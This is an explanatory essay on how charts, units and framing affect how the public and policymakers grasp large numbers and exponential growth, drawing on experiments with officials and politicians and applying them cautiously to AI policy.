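Charts of AI progress would be more informative with separate lines for separate kinds of work, because a single line for "AI" would average over the differences between them. On November 20, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable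 Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Labels, zooms and scale models

Better labels are the simplest way to improve a logarithmic chart. After their first attempt, the Lithuanian students saw two slides explaining the scale they had used, then the same chart with more labels and gridlines. Among computer science students with the logarithmic chart, correct readings of a single value rose from 35% to 89%. Among language students they rose only from 50% to 58%, which could be chance. The students with the linear chart also improved on the question about growth paths, from 61% to 93%. Since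 the slides and labels came together, and no group tried again without them, the experiment can't show whether labels alone would be enough.

Another option is to print the linear and logarithmic charts side by side. Romano and colleagues recommend this to newspapers that want to keep the logarithmic chart, but they did not test it and suspected that readers would look only at the linear one.

A series of linear charts at different scales avoids logarithms. For METR's graph, the first could run from zero to one minute, with GPT-2's two seconds a thirtieth of the way up. The second could run to one hour, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet five-sixths of the way up and the first chart's whole range in the bottom sixtieth. The third could run to 24 hours, with Opus 4.5 a fifth of the way up. An animated zoom would show the same scales in sequence.

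The best evidence for this design is the geology exercise with ten timelines. Students did not improve when an instructor merely showed them two timelines, so zooming out may not help much unless readers first guess where the old chart will fit on the new one.

Some charts show a number's leading digits and its power of ten separately, for example as the length and color of a bar. Readers can then see exact values over a huge range, but the largest amount can get the shortest bar. This would happen with $41 billion, $730 billion and $10.3 trillion, which are 4.1 × 10^10, 7.3 × 10^11 and 1.03 × 10^13. People who place 980 million and 2 billion close together on a number line already pay too little attention to how "million" and "billion" relate, and they might do no better with colors. This is a prediction from the number-line experiments, which did not include such charts.

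Physical displays can be much larger than printed charts. At one millimeter per million dollars, $41 billion is 41 meters long, the four companies' $730 billion is 730 meters, and $10.3 trillion is more than 10 kilometers. People can walk part of that distance or see it in a virtual-reality headset. The closest experiment is the one with the colored string, which changed students' ratings of budget cuts more clearly than their placement of numbers on a line. A headset might similarly make a large sum more memorable without helping people compare sums.

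Pictures of familiar objects may not help much either, to judge by the tools that restated weights and volumes as everyday objects.

### Bars, areas and volumes

Bars are easy to compare on a linear axis that starts at zero, because a bar twice as long stands for twice as much. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the designer has to choose where the bars begin. If they begin at $1 billion, the bar for $41 billion is 40% as long as the bar for $10.3 trillion. If they begin at $1 million, it is 66% as long, and if they begin at $10 billion, 20%. The smaller amount is actually 0.4% of the larger. Calling Bullshit's *Logarithmic scales* discusses how such bars conflict with the principle that the ink in a chart should be proportional to the numbers. It does not reject such bars outright, because the alternatives can be even more confusing. Dots avoid the problem because readers judge them by position,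 not length.

Drawings that use area or volume fit a wider range into a small space, but they make differences look smaller. The $10.3 trillion is about 251 times $41 billion, but if two squares represent the sums, the larger is only about 16 times as wide, and if two cubes do, only about 6 times. Readers who compare widths will greatly underestimate the ratio. Those who compare areas also tend to underestimate it, as in Stevens's formula with an exponent below 1. If the exponent were 0.7, for example, a square with 251 times the area would seem about 48 times as large.

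Cubes on a page are worse still, because a reader can compare their edges, front faces or volumes and get a ratio of 6, 40 or 251. Designers can also make a difference look too large. If one company spends ten times as much as another and the designer draws its stack of money ten times as tall and ten times as wide, the picture covers 100 times the area. If the stack is also ten times as deep, it has 1,000 times the volume.

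## Do policymakers make the same errors, and do the aids help them?

Smaller units and side-by-side comparisons have helped members of the public tell large amounts apart, but officials set the budgets and write the safety rules. Officials have more practice with such decisions, staff who can do the arithmetic, and formal procedures for weighing costs against benefits. Researchers have tested several thousand officials and politicians on spending, disease and evidence. None of the experiments described here was about AI, so applying their results to AI policy is an inference.

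### A thousand times the impact, ten times the value

*Understanding and increasing policymakers' sensitivity to program impact* (Toma and Bell, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 191 US federal employees from 22 agencies, most of them fairly senior. Each employee read descriptions of six invented programs and chose the highest cost at which they would fund each one, from a list that ran from less than $1,000 to $1 billion.

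The descriptions gave the number of people a program reached, what it achieved and how long the effect lasted. Toma and Bell multiplied these together to get the program's impact. Suppose an advertisement for a community health group reaches 1 million people and raises the share who click on it by 10 percentage points, and 1 in 100 of the extra clickers joins the group for a year. The impact is

1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 1 = 1,000 person-years

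which is much less impressive than "reaches 1 million people".

The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a government unit, surveyed employees about programs whose impact varied by a factor of up to 1,000 between versions. The employees' valuations rose with impact by an exponent of 0.33, where 1 would be proportionate, so they valued a program with 1,000 times the impact only about ten times as highly. *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, the office's paper on the survey, describes this as a 33% increase in value when impact doubles, but an exponent of 0.33 implies an increase of 26%.

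The exponent for the number of people reached was 0.24, so the employees valued a program three times as much when it reached 100 times as many people. This response was far from proportionate, but stronger than in the bird study, where payments rose by 10%. They responded most to how long the effect lasted, with an exponent of 0.58, perhaps because days and years are easy to grasp.

A flat response to a program's size isn't necessarily a mistake. A department can't spend more than its budget, and an official may gain something from launching any new program, whatever its size. But if officials respond more to size when the same facts are easier to use, their preferences can't fully explain the flat response.

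### Two aids that worked while people were using them

Toma and Bell tested two aids. One showed two versions of a program side by side, and the other, an "impact calculator", converted each possible total cost into a yearly cost per person who benefited. For the health group, a price of $1 million would appear as $1,000 per person. Employees could have worked this out from the description, so the calculator only saved them the effort.

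The last column of the table follows from the exponents. The public sample was 500 Americans who took a similar survey.

| Who judged, and how | Exponent | Increase in value for 1,000 times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| Federal employees, no aid | 0.33 | About 10 times |
| Federal employees, calculator | 0.53 | About 40 times |
| Federal employees, side by side | 0.59 | About 60 times |
| Public, no aid | 0.21 | About 4 times |
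| Public, calculator | 0.38 | About 14 times |
| Public, side by side | 0.46 | About 25 times |
| Public, both aids | 0.60 | About 60 times |

Without an aid, the employees seem to have done better than the public, but the difference was not statistically significant. Familiarity helped, since employees who saw programs from their own field responded more to impact. With both aids, the public did about as well as employees with one aid.

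Both aids worked mainly by lowering the value people gave to weak programs, and they hardly changed valuations of the strongest ones. The side-by-side aid also helped less than the table suggests. Employees could easily tell which of two programs had more impact, but they distinguished less well among the weaker programs, which differed by factors of 10 or 100.

Employees who had used an aid were also no more sensitive to impact when they later judged a program without one. An agency that wants its staff to be more sensitive to impact would therefore have to include the calculation in every briefing instead of training them once.

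Only 13% of the people invited completed the survey, and Toma and Bell recruited many of them through officials responsible for evidence, so typical federal employees may be less sensitive to impact. But the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* points out that the survey captured first impressions, while real funding decisions usually get more thought. The listed costs stopped at $1 billion, so the experiment does not show how officials would handle the hundreds of billions involved in AI.

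### When the unit of cost hardly mattered

A newer experiment with local officials suggests that changing the unit of cost may not be enough. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,713 people who work for US cities and counties, 2.5% of them elected. Participants saw tables with up to 15 facts about each of two programs and said which program they would recommend.

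Cheap programs were 5.7 percentage points more likely to be recommended than expensive ones. Showing the cost as a total, per participant or as a ratio of benefits to costs made little difference. Two differences may explain why this seems to contradict the impact calculator result. The cost per participant was the money divided by everyone who took part, including those for whom the program did nothing, while the calculator divided it by those who benefited. Spohn and colleagues' participants also always saw two programs together, so they could already compare them.

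The way the table described a program's results mattered more. In one scenario, a program lowers a city's eviction rate from 6% to 4.5%. The table could describe this as a fall of 25%, 1.5 percentage points, or half a standard deviation (a measure of how much cities differ). Programs with large effects were over 10 percentage points more likely to win a recommendation when the table gave the percentage change instead of either of the other measures. If this carries over to AI, officials may prefer a policy that "halves" the risk of catastrophe to one that lowers it "from 2% to 1%", though these could be the same policy.

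Participants also gave little weight to a study's sample size. Raising the sample from 20 to 5,000 makes an estimate about 16 times as precise, but it made a recommendation only 3.2 points more likely. By contrast, *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found that Brazilian mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of studies and valued larger studies more. The difference may come from the tasks, because the mayors were choosing information, while the American participants had a dozen other facts to consider.

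### Politicians, losses and lives

Politicians and civil servants also choose differently when the same number of deaths is described in different words. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. The staff imagined a disease that would infect 12,000 people and chose between two treatments. One group read that the first treatment would save 4,000 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 12,000 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The other group read that 8,000 people would die with the first treatment, while with the second there was a one-third chance that no one would die and a two-thirds chance that all 12,000 would.

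In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave a version of this problem to members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The figures for politicians and citizens come from the study's *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"*.

| Group | Chose the gamble, "saved" wording | Chose the gamble, "die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Development staff | 22% | 65% |
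| Members of parliament | 41% | 80% |
| Citizens of the same three countries | 36% | 71% |

The wording affected the politicians about as much as it did the citizens. In the development version, the "saved" wording does not say that everyone else dies, so some staff may have read the two wordings as different problems. The probabilities were one-third and two-thirds, so these results are not evidence about how officials treat a 1% chance.

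Another experiment by Sheffer and colleagues comes closer to testing sensitivity to scale. Politicians imagined that the government had lent small businesses $500 million and recovered either $450 million or $300 million. Officials now wanted another $100 million and promised that it would recover both the shortfall and the new money. Among the 382 politicians, 86% of those who read about a $50 million shortfall voted for the proposal, compared with 81% of those who read about a $200 million shortfall, a difference that was not statistically significant.

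The promised recovery was four times as large in the second case, but support was no higher. This looks like scope insensitivity, but a larger shortfall is also a reason to doubt the officials' forecast. Some politicians may have liked the proposal more because there was more to recover, while others liked it less because the program had done so badly. These reactions would cancel out in the total.

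### The same table, read through politics

Banuri and colleagues also tested whether political views affect how professionals read numbers. They showed staff a small table of results that required comparing proportions. Such tables can be tricky. Suppose 200 of 300 patients who used a skin cream got better, and so did 100 of 120 patients who didn't use the cream. More users than non-users recovered, but the recovery rate was 67% with the cream and 83% without it.

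Among the staff, 65% read the table correctly when it was about a skin cream, but 45% did when the same numbers were about the effect of minimum wages on the incomes of the poor. Only the skin cream study was an experiment, but the gap remained about as large after the researchers adjusted for how highly staff rated each study. Errors on the minimum wage table, but not the skin cream table, also varied with staff's views on income inequality. Staff who strongly favored equal incomes were about 6 percentage points less likely than neutral staff to read the table correctly when it showed that minimum wages hurt the poor. Those who strongly favored unequal incomes were about 7 points less likely to read it correctly when it showed that minimum wages helped the poor.

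An official may therefore misread a figure about AI because they have trouble understanding the number or because they dislike the conclusion it supports. Clearer units would help more with the first problem than with the second.

Discussion helped with only some of these errors. In a follow-up, 81 British development economists answered alone in the morning and most answered again in pairs in the afternoon. Their reading of the table improved by about 12%, though they may just have benefited from a second attempt. The effect of the "saved" and "die" wordings did not shrink.

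### Did governments act late because they misjudged growth?

*Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) argues that governments tend to respond too late to threats that grow exponentially. Officials may underestimate the growth themselves, or they may see it correctly but answer to voters who don't. The paper's main examples are COVID-19 and climate change, but it also mentions AI as a technology that regulators may fail to keep up with.

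The evidence about officials is thin. Kunreuther and Slovic (2021), in *Learning from the COVID-19 Pandemic to Address Climate Change*, state that leaders and policymakers find exponential growth hard to understand. They illustrate such growth with US case counts, which rose from 70 at the end of February 2020 to 188,049 at the end of March. Someone who extended the average daily increase since the first US case, on January 21, would have expected about 125 cases by the end of March. But testing also expanded that month, so part of the rise came from finding infections that had gone unnoticed. Teichman and Zamir identify only one behavioral study in their review that had policymakers among its participants, Wagenaar and Sagaria's flawed 1975 experiment, which included members of a Pennsylvania conservation committee.

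Delay certainly did harm. In a simulation of New York City that Teichman and Zamir cite, social distancing a week earlier would have cut cases by the end of May from about 203,000 to 41,000. But the simulation doesn't show why officials delayed. New York's mayor postponed closing schools until the city's head of disease control threatened to resign. An official who waits despite expert warnings may have failed to grasp how fast cases were growing, but may also be worried about the economy or angry parents. Teichman and Zamir acknowledge that strong claims about what caused such delays are impossible.

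They propose giving a larger role to experts who use mathematical models. The UK government was inclined to wait in March 2020 but ordered a lockdown after researchers at Imperial College published projections. Giving tools to people who lack expertise is less promising, since a calculator doesn't help someone who enters the wrong formula. In one experiment, people who could use a calculator or pencil and paper underestimated exponential growth just as much as people who couldn't.

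### What budget rules and a price per life can do

Governments also have routines that make officials less reliant on their intuitions about a number. In the US, the Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost the government, usually over ten years. Legislators can then compare bills over the same period, which avoids the confusion between totals and yearly rates that is common in discussions of AI spending. But these estimates cover public money, not what technology companies spend on data centers or what a catastrophe would cost.

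Cost-benefit analysis deals more directly with scope insensitivity. US agencies that regulate safety assign a fixed dollar value to each expected death that a rule prevents. If the value is $10 million, preventing 2,000 deaths is worth $20 billion and preventing 200,000 is worth $2 trillion. The estimated benefit is proportional to the number of deaths prevented, even if the analyst feels the same about both numbers.

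For extinction caused by AI, the calculation also needs a probability, which can't be estimated from past events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, the college graduates' estimate was 2% or 1 in 30 million, depending on how the question was asked. If an agency used those estimates, removing the risk would be worth $1.6 quadrillion at the higher probability and $2.7 billion at the lower one. A fixed value per life keeps the result proportional to the number of deaths, but it doesn't correct for the effect of the survey question on the probability.

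The larger figure is also more than ten times what the world produces in a year, so no government could spend it. Economists derive the value of a life from how people trade money against small risks to themselves, such as by accepting higher pay for dangerous work, and did not design it for a disaster that kills everyone.

Formal analysis can also hide a bias rather than remove it. Banuri and colleagues note that policy staff are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers and burying doubtful assumptions in footnotes and appendices. A reader who wants to know why the total in an AI risk analysis is so high or low should look first for the probability it assumes.

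### Has a number bias changed an AI policy?

The studies described here show that officials can respond weakly to scale and strongly to wording, but none shows that this has shaped an AI law, and such laws have many other causes. Spohn and colleagues' participants were 8.9 points more likely to recommend a program with favorable politics, such as support from the city council, than one with unfavorable politics, which is a larger effect than that of a program's cost.

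We can't tell from a legislator's vote alone whether they misjudged a magnitude. Suppose a legislator supports safety rules for AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations but opposes lowering the threshold to 10^25. They may think the two numbers are nearly the same and see no reason to change the bill. But someone who understands the tenfold difference could vote the same way because they want to protect a company in their district, because they dislike regulation in general, or because lobbyists for the affected developers made a good case.

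Researchers could test the first explanation by giving legislators the same bill with the thresholds written either as powers of ten or as "ten times as much computing". If they assigned the versions at random, the two groups would have similar interests and ideologies, so a clear difference in support would have to come from the wording. The result would not show how much the wording matters in a real vote, where legislators also hear from party leaders, companies and constituents.

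Lobbying and number bias can also influence the same decision. For example, a lobbyist might sway a legislator who has trouble with numbers by picking the unit that makes a safety program look cheap or wasteful.
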